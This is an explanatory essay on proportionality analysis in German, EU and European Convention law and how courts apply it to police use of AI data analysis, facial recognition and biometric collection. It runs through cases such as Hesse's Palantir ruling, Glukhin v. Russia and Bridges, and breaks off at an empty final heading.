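# Proportionality Analysis in Law and Its Use in Judging AI Regulation

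## The four-step test and how European courts adopted it

European courts use proportionality analysis to decide whether the state may limit a right. Few rights in European law are absolute. A constitution or treaty protects the right to private life, free expression or the choice of an occupation, but lets the state limit that right for certain reasons and within certain bounds. Lawyers call a state measure that limits a right an interference, and every interference needs a justification. *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities* (De Hert, 2024) defines the doctrine as the rule that a limitation is justifiable if and only if it is proportionate.

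German judges developed the test, and two international courts adopted it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ("the Court of Justice") sits in Luxembourg, interprets EU law and can strike down EU legislation. Its main text on rights is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union ("the Charter"), binding since 2009. The European Court of Human Rights ("the Strasbourg court") hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention"), a 1950 treaty, and is not an EU body.

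### The four steps

Suppose a town runs a swimming pool where thieves keep stealing from the lockers. The council puts video cameras in the changing rooms, and some swimmers go to court, arguing that the cameras violate their right to private life.

The court first asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, meaning a purpose for which the state may limit the right in question. Preventing theft is such a purpose, and most governments can name an acceptable one. The court then assesses suitability, which is whether the measure can contribute to its purpose. The measure need not solve the whole problem, so cameras that deter some thieves and help to identify others are suitable even if some still get away.

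Necessity is harder to satisfy. A measure is necessary only if no equally effective measure would restrict the right less. Better locks or an attendant would spare the bathers' privacy, and if either stopped as many thefts, the cameras would be unlawful. If the council has tried both and the thefts continued, the cameras pass this step because neither alternative is as effective.

The last step, balancing (also called proportionality in the strict sense), requires the gain to justify the severity of the interference. Fewer stolen wallets are a real gain, but they don't justify filming everyone who undresses, so the town has to accept some theft. A court can reach that result only by balancing, because in the earlier steps it takes as given how much theft the council wants to prevent and checks whether the council could prevent as much while interfering less with the right.

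Courts check that a measure is lawful before they apply any of these steps. The measure must rest on law that people can find and whose effects they can foresee. The Convention requires an interference to be "in accordance with the law" or "prescribed by law". If the pool's manager had put up the cameras without a statute or by-law authorising them, the bathers would win without any discussion of theft or privacy. The distinction matters in practice because a legislature can supply a missing legal basis by passing a law, but even the clearest law does not justify a disproportionate measure.

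### Germany: from police officers to legislatures

The most famous case in the early German history of the test was in fact about lawfulness. In 1879 the Berlin police issued an ordinance to protect the view of, and from, a national monument on the Kreuzberg, a hill near the city. They used it to refuse a landowner permission to build a four-storey block of flats, and he sued. Durner's *Kreuzbergerkenntnis* describes the Prussian Higher Administrative Court's decision of 14 June 1882. A code of 1794 required the police to maintain public peace, safety and order and to avert danger. The interior ministry read "order" to include the general welfare, but the court rejected that reading. It held that a grossly ugly building might disturb public order but a somewhat poorer view did not, and that a state that wanted to protect views would have to pass a special law. The ordinance was void because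 no statute authorised it.

The judges therefore did not need to ask whether the height limit was excessive. They established that a court would hold the police to the limits of their legal powers, and all later developments depended on this. Durner treats the ruling as the first in a series in which the same court went on to decide what counts as a danger, whom the police may act against, and when their action is proportionate. These rulings influenced the Prussian police statute of 1931.

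Prussian judges had used proportionality to restrain officials. After the Second World War, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, or BVerfG) applied it to legislatures as well. Its leading early ruling is the Pharmacy judgment (*Apotheken-decision*, 1958). The statute at issue allowed a new pharmacy to open only if the public needed it and it could support itself without undermining the business of nearby pharmacies. The German constitution protects the free choice of an occupation but also lets the legislature regulate occupations, and the court held that the two could be reconciled only "by careful balancing" in each case.

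The court then graded the legislature's freedom by the depth of the interference:

- Rules on how people practise an occupation need only sensible reasons of the common good.
- Entry conditions that candidates can meet by their own efforts, such as training, must not be out of proportion to the goal of competent practice.
- Entry conditions that candidates cannot influence, such as the state of the local market, are in general justifiable only against serious dangers to a paramount community interest, and those dangers must be provable or highly probable.

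A legislature may move to a more severe level only if it can show that measures at the milder level would very probably not deal with the danger.

All four steps are present here, though not yet as a numbered list. The BVerfG said that protecting established businesses from competition could never justify such a restriction (legitimate aim). It also undertook to check whether a statute could do anything against the alleged danger (suitability) and whether milder rules would have been enough (necessity). The pharmacy rule failed because, as things then stood, the constitution allowed no conditions on opening a pharmacy that lay outside the applicant's control, according to the headnote reprinted by Juraexamen.info, a German site for law students.

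### EU law: from maize deposits to telephone records

The test reached the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg through a dispute over an export deposit. In 1967 a Frankfurt trading company obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal and paid a deposit to guarantee the export. It exported about 11,500 tonnes before the licence expired, and a German agency kept about 17,000 marks of the deposit, as European farm regulations required. A Frankfurt court thought the deposit system violated the German constitution, including its principle of proportionality.

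In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), the Court of Justice partly agreed with the German judges. It held that Community law (as EU law then was) could not be judged against national constitutions, because the law would then differ from state to state. But it also held that respect for fundamental rights was one of the general principles of Community law, inspired by the constitutional traditions of the member states. The court then reasoned much as a German court would have. It found that the authorities needed reliable forecasts of trade, and it considered two milder systems. Declarations by exporters would come too late and carry no guarantee, and fines would be hard to collect from traders in other countries. The court then compared the cost of lodging the deposit with the value of the goods, found the burden not excessive, and upheld the deposit system.

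Rodopoulos (2017), in *The dialectical function of the principle of proportionality*, reports that scholars widely regard this as the Court's first proportionality test. In the same case, however, the German government argued that the Court had already accepted the principle on various occasions. The member states later wrote the principle into the treaties. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union now provides that EU action must not exceed what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives, whether or not that action affects anyone's rights. Limits on rights fall under Article 52(1) of the Charter. Under that article, as the Court of Justice restated it in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), a limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be proportionate, which means necessary for an objective of general interest or for protecting the rights of others. The "essence"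 is the core of the right, which the state may not limit for any reason, so it is not subject to balancing.

The wording of the test is much the same across the EU cases, but how closely judges examine the measure varies and often decides the case. In 1988 the EU's member governments, acting through the Council, banned the use of certain hormones in livestock farming. The trade federation Fedesa and several drug makers challenged the ban on almost every step of the test. They argued that it was unsuitable because nobody could enforce it and it would create a black market, that it was unnecessary because information would calm worried consumers, and that the losses to traders were excessive.

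The Court of Justice's *Fedesa and Others* (1990) accepts that a ban on an economic activity must satisfy all these conditions, but adds a qualification that has shaped EU law ever since. Because the treaty gives the legislature political responsibilities and corresponding discretion in agricultural policy, judges will strike down a measure in that field only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. The applicants said that science had shown the five hormones to be safe. The Court declined to order an inquiry into their safety. National authorities disagreed about the danger, and it was for the Council to choose a response. Labelling might be less onerous, but the Council was entitled to think that it would not remove the trade barriers created by differing national rules. The Court also held that the importance of the objectives could justify even "substantial negative financial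 consequences for certain traders".

The reasoning is as much about who should decide as about hormones, because judges who chose between a ban and a label for a disputed risk would be making farm policy. The Court has since applied the same standard in other fields where the EU legislature makes complex political, economic and social choices. In those fields a challenger has to show an obvious error, and pointing to a plausible alternative is rarely enough.

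Privacy cases had the opposite outcome. A 2006 directive required telecommunications companies to keep records of everyone's calls, texts and emails for six months to two years, so that the authorities could use them against serious crime. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said or wrote. A campaign group challenged the directive in Ireland, and more than 11,000 people did so in Austria. The Court held that the directive violated fundamental rights, and *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (Fabbrini, 2015) calls the ruling a milestone.

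In Digital Rights Ireland the Court of Justice said that the legislature's discretion depends on the field, the right at stake, and the seriousness and purpose of the interference. The interference was particularly serious and affected practically the whole population of Europe, so the legislature had less discretion and the Court had to review the directive strictly. The directive still passed the early steps, because fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and the records were suitable for it, even though some criminals would communicate anonymously. It failed on necessity. Limits on the protection of personal data may go only as far as is "strictly necessary", but the directive covered people without even a remote link to crime and made no exception for those under a duty of professional secrecy. It also set no objective criterion for deciding which crimes were serious enough to justify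 access to the records, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.

Uncertainty thus had opposite effects in the two cases. The Council could ban hormones whose danger was in dispute, and makers who believed them safe had to bear the loss. In the telephone records case, the legislature had to set the limits itself, and its measure failed because it had not done so. EU law has since expressly allowed police to process sensitive data, such as biometrics, only where strictly necessary.

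### Strasbourg: "necessary in a democratic society"

The Convention does not list the four steps. Its articles on private life, religion, expression and assembly permit interferences that have a basis in law, serve a listed aim, and are "necessary in a democratic society". The Strasbourg court gave that phrase its lasting interpretation in a 1976 case about a schoolbook.

Handyside, a London publisher, published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook for readers aged twelve to eighteen with a frank section on sex. The authorities seized and destroyed hundreds of copies, and English courts convicted him under the obscenity statutes. In the *Handyside case*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that these measures were "prescribed by law" and had a legitimate aim, the protection of morals. The dispute was over whether they were necessary. The judges held that necessity implies a "pressing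 social need" and that any restriction must be "proportionate to the legitimate aim pursued". This sense of "necessary" is stricter than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable", but less strict than "indispensable".

National authorities initially decide whether the need exists. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that European countries had no common conception of morals, and that officials and judges in close contact with their own society were better placed than an international court to assess what it required. This room for judgment is called the margin of appreciation. It is limited, and the Court described it as going "hand in hand with a European supervision" that covers both the legislation and individual decisions applying it. The Court also insisted that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", but it found no violation because the English courts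 had been entitled to think that the book would harm many of its young readers.

The margin of appreciation resembles Fedesa, where the Court of Justice deferred to the EU legislature on a matter of policy. But the Strasbourg court defers for different reasons. It is an international court, and the Convention makes each state primarily responsible for securing rights.

The Strasbourg court also reasons more loosely than the four steps suggest. In Handyside it considered "the case as a whole" and asked whether the national authorities' reasons were "relevant and sufficient". It assessed the age of the readers, the low price, the planned circulation and the tone of particular passages together. The court still often reasons this way. Rodopoulos finds that such case-by-case reasoning makes its decisions hard to predict. He adds that the Court of Justice usually does not separate necessity from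 balancing. De Hert goes further, arguing that many judgments do not follow the steps and that academics who describe a uniform test are often describing what they would like courts to do.

A government that loses a case knows it should look for a milder tool if it failed on necessity, and that it must accept less of what it wanted if it failed on balancing. If the judges weigh everything together, it may not learn which it has to do.

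### Two questions about AI

The test can answer two questions about artificial intelligence. One is whether the state's own use of AI is justified. For instance, police forces use live facial recognition software, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. This interferes with those people's privacy, and the closest precedent among the cases above is Digital Rights Ireland. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a question of this kind in 2023, when it ruled on police data analysis software.

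The other question is whether a law that restricts AI is justified. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others. It interferes with companies' freedom to build, sell and use their products, and its legitimate aim may well be to protect privacy. Fedesa is the closer precedent for this kind of case, and a challenger is much less likely to succeed.

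## The case for the test: courts that limited police use of AI and biometric data

In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy argues that anyone who accepts constitutional rights must also accept proportionality analysis. He distinguishes rules, which a state either obeys or breaks, from principles, which it must fulfil as far as the facts and competing principles allow. The German constitution's abolition of the death penalty is a rule, so no gain in safety could justify an exception. Alexy treats most rights as principles because privacy and free speech conflict with each other and with public safety, so they cannot all be fully protected.

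The steps of the test follow from this. Germany once made falconers pass a shooting examination, which failed the suitability step because it restricted their freedom without improving falconry. It also banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits because shoppers might take them for chocolate. The ban failed the necessity step because a label would have protected shoppers just as well. In both cases the state could have spared the right without hindering its aim, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck the measures down. When every option harms some principle, judges have to balance. Under Alexy's "law of balancing", the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

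Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, defends the test because it disciplines judges. A judge who must address the aim, the alternatives and the burden in turn shows critics where to attack the reasoning. Alexy borrows Barak's phrase that such a structure brings "order into legal thought". Mattias Kumm, a German constitutional scholar, argues that winning a vote does not by itself justify a burden to the people who bear it. The state owes each of them reasons they could reasonably accept, and a court applying the test makes the state produce those reasons. Kumm's argument does not depend on measurement, so it could hold even if Alexy's arithmetic failed.

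### Alexy's weight formula

The arithmetic is a reply to critics, among them the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who said that judges have no rational standard for weighing. According to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Alexy answered with his laws of balancing in the 1980s and added the weight formula in the early 2000s. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, gives the complete version:

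Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The letter i stands for the right that the state limits and j for the principle on the other side, such as public safety.

- **Iᵢ** is the severity of the interference with the right. **Iⱼ** is the harm that the competing principle would suffer if the state did not interfere.
- **Wᵢ** and **Wⱼ** are abstract weights, which the two principles have before anyone looks at the case. Life weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes, but many principles weigh the same, and equal weights cancel out.
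- **Rᵢ** and **Rⱼ** are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.
- **Wᵢⱼ** is the result, the weight of the right in this case. Above 1 the right prevails, and below 1 the competing principle does. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and the legislature may choose.

Alexy scores severity, importance and abstract weight as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). He scores reliability as 1 if the assumption is certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. The numbers double at each level because he thinks a right becomes harder to override the more serious the interference is.

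Suppose a city wants to use live facial recognition at its main station to find people who are planning violent attacks. The system scans every traveller and stores their movements for a month, which is a serious interference (4). The interference is also certain (1), since the cameras will record everyone who passes. Preventing attacks is a serious matter too (4), and the abstract weights are equal. The result therefore depends on how sure the city is that the system would prevent any attacks.

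| Scheme | Evidence of benefit | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores everyone's movements | Certain | (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1) = 1 | Stalemate: the city may go ahead |
| Stores everyone's movements | Plausible | (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 2 | The right prevails |
| Stores everyone's movements | Not evidently false | (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ¼) = 4 | The right prevails clearly |
| Deletes non-matching faces at once | Plausible | (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 1 | Stalemate: the city may go ahead |

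Doubt about the benefit makes an otherwise lawful scheme unlawful, even though the threat and the cameras are the same. The city can then look for better evidence or build a less intrusive system. Under Alexy's second law of balancing, the more serious an interference is, the more certain the facts used to justify it must be. Alexy also uses the formula to infer from a decision how the court weighed the interests. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the country's ban on cannabis although it found the legislature's view of the dangers only "maintainable", which scores ½. The public health side could therefore reach at most 4 × ½ = 2, so the court must have regarded the loss of liberty as no more than moderate.

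The ratings determine the result. Someone who rates the original station scheme as only a moderate interference gets ½ when the benefit is certain, so the city wins easily. Alexy accepts this. His numbers stand for claims such as "this interference is serious", which judges have to argue for in words.

He offers a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic* as evidence that they can. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court awarded him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free speech. It found the first insult moderate at most, because it belonged to a running joke about many people's names, and rejected damages for it. It found the second insult seriously humiliating and upheld damages for it. Someone could dispute either rating, but they would be disputing how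 serious a specific insult was.

### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program made by the American company Palantir. The state's police used it, under the name hessenDATA, to search previously separate databases and find links between people, places and objects. Hesse passed a law to authorise this in 2018. Hamburg adopted a similar law in 2019 but had not yet used it when both laws came before the Federal Constitutional Court in *Automated data analysis* (2023), decided on 16 February. Police in Hesse used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of these were precautionary, meaning that officers were trying to prevent serious offences and the law did not require any specific danger. The court reviewed only this precautionary power.

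The right at stake was informational self-determination, a person's control over the use of their own data. The police had already collected the data, but the court treated the analysis as a separate interference with that right because it could produce new knowledge, even something close to a full personality profile.

The court took two paragraphs to find that the laws passed the first three steps. Their aim was legitimate, since police faced growing amounts of mixed data and might miss signs of imminent serious crime. The software was suitable for finding such signs. It was also necessary, because no method that intruded less could produce the same intelligence equally well. The court then spent more than a hundred paragraphs on balancing and found that the laws failed that step.

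It began with how severe such an interference can be, and graded it by several factors:

- **Data.** Severity rises with the amount of data and with the number of innocent people in it. Hesse's platform automatically took in police case files, which name witnesses, people who file complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. A law can reduce severity by excluding biometric data, for example.
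- **Method.** Looking up a known name is mild. Searching for statistical oddities without a concrete lead is much more intrusive, and software that rates how dangerous a person is makes the interference particularly serious.
- **Error.** It matters how often the technology goes wrong and whether anyone has a procedure for finding and correcting mistakes.
- **Discrimination.** Automation can prevent discrimination by police, but it can also amplify it.
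- **Traceability.** If nobody can follow how the software linked two people, neither those people nor a supervisor can correct the result.

The danger that police must show depends on how serious the interference is. For a serious interference, the court demands an "identifiable danger" to a particularly weighty interest such as life, liberty or the security of the state. Specific facts, not just general experience of crime, must indicate what kind of incident may occur, that it may occur within a foreseeable time, and who may be involved. For a less serious interference, the law may require only one of the two elements, either an identifiable danger or a particularly weighty interest. If the software only speeds up what officers could realistically have found by hand, it may be enough that they respect the purposes for which the police collected the data.

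The laws in Hesse and Hamburg put almost no limits on data or methods, so the strictest standard applied, which required an identifiable danger. Both laws set a much lower threshold, allowing analysis in "justified individual cases" to prevent listed offences.

Officials from Hesse answered that their officers were more careful than the law required, running a precautionary analysis only if someone had committed a listed offence, or the facts suggested that someone had, and similar offences seemed likely to follow. Hamburg's legislature had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that self-learning software would not make the assessments. Both governments could also point out that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. The court accepted none of this as a limit, because it measures severity by the interferences that are "legally possible". Both laws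 allowed self-learning systems and machine ratings of individuals, whether or not the police used them.

The police can abandon good practice without asking parliament, which is a reason for that approach even though it may look harsh on a force that has behaved well. The court also pointed out that people rarely learn that police have analysed their data, so the lawsuits that would normally clarify a vague power do not happen.

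The court voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023, under strict conditions. Police had to suspect a particularly serious offence and expect similar crimes that would threaten life, limb or national security. They also had to justify each analysis in writing and exclude data from phone tapping and similar surveillance. The court told both legislatures how to make such a law valid. They could reserve the powerful tool for identifiable dangers, or allow its use earlier if the statute limited the data and methods. Several German states have since passed new laws.

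This is strong evidence for the defenders. A court that stopped after necessity would have upheld both laws, because police could not get the same intelligence less intrusively. The rulings fit Alexy's theory less closely. The danger threshold works much like his second law of balancing, since it requires firmer facts for deeper interferences. But the judges wrote a general scheme for legislatures, without assigning numbers or weighing one person's privacy against one threatened crime. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his theory fails to describe how German judges review legislation, although it also defends proportionality, in more modest terms.

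### Self-learning systems and air passengers

The German judges were particularly worried that self-learning software could refine the profiles that officers use, or create new ones, and drift so far from its original programming that the state could no longer supervise it. They therefore held that a legislature must expressly exclude self-learning systems if it wants to allow analysis before any identifiable danger exists. In other police work, such systems need special procedural safeguards.

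On this point the Federal Constitutional Court cited *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice about the EU directive on screening air passengers' booking records. The directive requires authorities to compare the records with criteria fixed in advance. The Court of Justice held that this requirement rules out self-learning systems that change their criteria without human intervention. If nobody can explain why a program picked out a passenger, the passenger cannot properly contest the result in court. Authorities may still screen passengers automatically against criteria that people have set and can explain.

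### Fingerprints and photographs of suspects

Recognition software needs stored faces or fingerprints to search, so rules on what police may collect also limit how they can later use the software. Two recent Court of Justice judgments concern collection, and neither involves an algorithm. Both apply the strict necessity standard, which a 2016 EU directive sets for police.

The first, *Policejní presidium* (20 November 2025), came from the Czech Republic. Police had taken fingerprints, photographs and a DNA sample from a deputy minister who was charged, and later convicted, for helping an ineligible association obtain a subsidy. MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)*, a legal commentary, explains why the Court accepted the Czech rules. The statute permits but does not require police to take such data from people suspected or accused of intentional crimes. Czech courts had also told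 police to consider the seriousness and circumstances of the offence and the person's criminal history and personality. The Court held that such case law can form part of the legal basis if people can find it and foresee its effects. It also did not require a maximum storage period, as long as the law sets suitable dates for reviewing whether police still need the data.

*Comdribus* (19 March 2026) began when Paris police detained a climate activist in May 2020 over a demonstration held without notice. He gave his name but refused to let officers photograph or fingerprint him. A court acquitted him of organising the demonstration but fined him €300 for the refusal. *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data solely* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports the Court's ruling that reasonable suspicion of an offence does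 not by itself make collection strictly necessary. National law must state the concrete purposes of collection. Police must decide in each case whether they need the data, and they must give reasons, which may be brief. A state may punish a refusal only if the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate.

On paper, the two cases differ in whether police "may" or "must" take biometric data, a distinction that offers little protection if officers use their discretion to fingerprint everyone. The duty to give reasons strengthens that protection. eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*, a note in a journal of European criminal law, points out that a court's later review cannot replace reasons given by the police. It expects the ruling to end the routine collection of biometric data after every arrest, which is standard in many countries.

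The Czech ruling is also compatible with the German one. The Court of Justice looked beyond the statute, which the German judges refused to do, but published case law saved the Czech statute. The Court of Justice did not let the Czech police use their unpublished internal rules to prove that they had complied with the directive, and the German judges similarly did not let Hesse rely on its unwritten practice.

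### Facial recognition in the Moscow underground

The European Court of Human Rights' leading case on facial recognition is *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard cutout of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the trip on the messaging service Telegram and identified Glukhin in less than two days. A week after the protest they arrested him at an underground station and, according to him, said that facial recognition cameras had picked him out. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not notifying the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

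Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Strasbourg judges accepted that they had, because nothing else explained how quickly the police had identified him and the government never expressly denied it. If the judges had insisted on proof, the police could have avoided any review by keeping their use of the technology secret.

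The judges unanimously found two violations. The arrest and fine violated the protester's freedom of expression. He had protested peacefully and disrupted nothing, and the Russian courts gave no reason for punishing him except that he had broken the notification rule. The use of facial recognition violated his right to private life. The judges called it particularly intrusive and required a high level of justification, with the highest level for live facial recognition. The data also revealed his political opinions, so it needed extra protection. The judges weighed this intrusion against a minor offence that Russian law did not class as criminal, and found that the measures met no "pressing social need".

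The judges strongly doubted that the Russian rules were good enough to count as law, because the rules allowed biometric processing in connection with any court proceedings and did not limit whom police could target. But the judges based their conclusion on necessity, so Russia would have lost even with a clearer statute.

In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition may in general be justified under the Convention. Cocito (2024) regrets this in a commentary of the same name. She notes that the judges did not ask whether the technology is inherently incompatible with the essence of the right to private life, and did not address the fact that live facial recognition targets everyone equally. She concludes that the judgment sets no precedent for those who want a complete ban.

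The facts also made the balancing easy, because the court weighed a severe interference against a missing notification. Using a camera to scan thousands of passers-by for one person wanted for murder would be a much harder case. English courts have already heard challenges to police watchlists.

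## The case against balancing, and how far the test constrains judges

The police data laws in Hesse and Hamburg passed the first three steps easily and failed only at balancing. Defenders of the test count that as a success. Its best-known critics argue that balancing is the wrong way for a court to treat a right, even when the court upholds the right.

### Habermas and the priority of rights

Jürgen Habermas objects to balancing in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) because he thinks it confuses norms with values. A norm is binding, and a person either complies with it or doesn't. People hold values such as security or prosperity more or less strongly, and they give up some of one to get more of another. Habermas argues that rights are norms and that a court that balances them turns them into values. Privacy then competes with police efficiency on equal terms and is overridden whenever the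 gain in efficiency is large enough. He compares the priority of rights to a "fire wall" that collapses once any policy argument can outweigh a right.

He also doubts that anyone can balance rationally. He thinks judges have no standard for weighing, so they either decide arbitrarily or follow customary priorities without examining them. He would have them describe all the circumstances of the case and then ask which of the valid norms fits it best.

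Alexy's weight formula is mainly a reply to the charge that balancing is irrational, and he supports it with cases that are easy to rate. In one, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a duty on tobacco companies to print health warnings on their packets. Alexy argues that the warning is a light burden on a business and the dangers of smoking are a weighty reason for it, so it is clear which side should win without any measurement.

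The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps that beat ordinary policy goals. In *Proportionality—a benefit to human rights?*, Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister (2012) defend a "weak trump model" that combines this idea with balancing. Under this model, a right has priority, but a strong enough public interest can still defeat it.

Alexy's own formula gives rights no such advantage, since the state wins when the two sides weigh equally. Judges could reverse that rule, and EU law already exempts the essence of a right from balancing. Both would partly answer Habermas. Outside the essence, though, a large enough gain in security could still justify any loss of privacy, which is what he objects to.

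### Tsakyrakis and the missing scale

In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), the Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis calls the test itself a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity". Weighing requires a common scale, and he sees none on which a judge could compare free speech with religious feeling. He argues that judges who talk about weights are making moral judgments, which they avoid defending by using the language of measurement. In a later essay, *Total Freedom*, he adds that balancing puts human rights on a par with every other interest. He thinks people who disagree about what respect for persons requires can settle the matter only by moral argument.

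Tsakyrakis's main example is *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994). An association in Innsbruck planned to show *Das Liebeskonzil*, a film that caricatured Christian belief. The Catholic Church complained, and a prosecutor had the film seized under a law against disparaging religious doctrines. The Strasbourg court found no violation, because the Austrian courts had to balance artistic freedom against respect for religious beliefs and had not erred in doing so. Tsakyrakis thinks that religious feelings should not have been weighed at all. Whether offence gives believers any claim to stop a film is a moral question, he argues, and a court that weighs their feelings has already assumed that it does.

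Alexy replies that judges can compare two things without a common unit by asking how much each matters from the standpoint of the constitution and ranking the answers. Madhav Khosla, whose reply is summarized in Law and Other Things' *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review*, accepts that some kinds of balancing are objectionable but denies that the test requires them.

Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a constitutional lawyer in São Paulo, thinks Tsakyrakis chose the wrong target. In *Balancing may be everywhere, but the proportionality test is not* (2023), he points out that the test is more than balancing, because a measure must first be suitable and necessary. Judges also balance outside the test, for instance when they interpret a statute. The full test compares a state measure, usually a law, with a higher norm such as a constitution. In the Innsbruck case, the Strasbourg judges asked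 only whether the Austrian courts had applied Austrian law properly. Even Klatt and Meister, who defend proportionality, concede that the judges never asked whether the seizure was suitable and did not properly review its necessity. Da Silva argues that the court could have protected the film if it had put the Austrian blasphemy provision itself through the test.

His distinction also weakens one of the defenders' examples. Alexy uses the *Titanic* case to show that judges can balance rationally, but da Silva notes that the court was not applying the proportionality test there either. Nobody had challenged the statute on damages, and the judges balanced only to interpret it without restricting free speech too much.

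The steps before balancing also help only when a measure fails one of them, and in Hesse the measure passed them all. Powerful surveillance tools will often pass them, since the breadth that makes these tools intrusive also makes them effective. The outcome then depends on balancing, so Tsakyrakis's objection applies in full.

### Bridges: do slight intrusions add up?

South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff with live facial recognition during a pilot project, and Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this in court. The software automatically deleted the image of anyone who did not match the watchlist, according to the court's media summary, which barnoldlaw's *Biometrics and automated facial recognition* (2020) reprints.

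In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three of his five grounds. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a commentary by barristers, calls this "a narrow victory". According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Police use of facial recognition technology infringes European Convention on Human Rights*, the court found that the legal framework gave officers too much discretion over whom they put on a watchlist and where they used facial recognition cameras. It also found that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, and that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

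None of these findings means that the police scanned too many people for too little benefit. Bridges had argued that the lower court should have counted the intrusion on everyone whose face the cameras captured, not only on him. The Court of Appeal rejected this. The effect on Bridges was negligible, as was the effect on each of the others, and the judges refused to multiply it by the number of people scanned. They held that balancing calls for judgment and is not a mathematical exercise. SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020), a report for technology lawyers, put this part of the ruling in its headline. This part did not change the outcome, because the police had already lost on lawfulness.

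Refusing to multiply a burden by the number of people who bear it has some merit, because if a million people each lose one second, nobody has suffered a serious harm. But a crowd can lose something that no single member loses, such as the general expectation that people can walk through a city or join a protest without identifying themselves. The method also biases the comparison toward the measure under review if a court adds up the benefits across the public but looks at the burden one person at a time, since scanning an entire city would then be no harder to justify than scanning one street.

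Other European courts have given weight to the number of people affected. In Digital Rights Ireland, the Court of Justice stressed that the interference affected practically the whole population, and the German judges in 2023 treated an interference as more severe the more innocent people it covered. The four steps do not determine which approach is right, which supports Tsakyrakis's criticism. Still, the English judges stated their choice openly, so others can challenge it.

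### Thompson and Carlo: a case without proportionality

The next major English challenge did not involve proportionality. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the Metropolitan Police's software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. While the case was pending, the police replaced their policy, publishing the new one on 11 September 2024. The claimants extended their claim to the new policy and later settled their complaint about the old one, with a payment to Thompson, so the court had only the new policy to review.

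In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim on 21 April. The judges recorded that the claimants did not raise justification or proportionality. They had to decide only whether the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions and so count as law under the Convention.

The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be at a particular place. William Page, a legal scholar at Birmingham who analysed the judgment for the blog Inforrm, says police identify crime hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London, scoring each one on three years of crime data, and selecting those in the top quarter of the local command area. They also use "operational experience",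 which the claimants thought too vague. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges read this as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, "a far cry" from one officer's hunch. They also found that the policy contained the criteria for people and places that had been missing in Bridges.

The claimants had commissioned a mathematician's analysis of how much of London the policy would let police cover. The judges excluded it because the technology's reach and effectiveness were irrelevant to whether the policy was clear. That evidence would have been central in a proportionality case. A policy that let police scan every high street in the country could meet the lawfulness requirement if it were precise enough.

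The judgment is not evidence that balancing fails to protect people, because nobody asked the court to balance. Bridges may have discouraged the claimants from asking. Proportionality did enter the case through the policy, which requires officers to assess it before every deployment, including the risk of deterring lawful protest. The High Court counted this duty as a safeguard. It examined whether the policy guided those assessments, but did not check whether officers reached the right answer in any of them.

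Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that Carlo said she and Thompson planned to appeal. An appeal on the same grounds would still not decide whether the scanning is proportionate.

### What the Croydon figures can show

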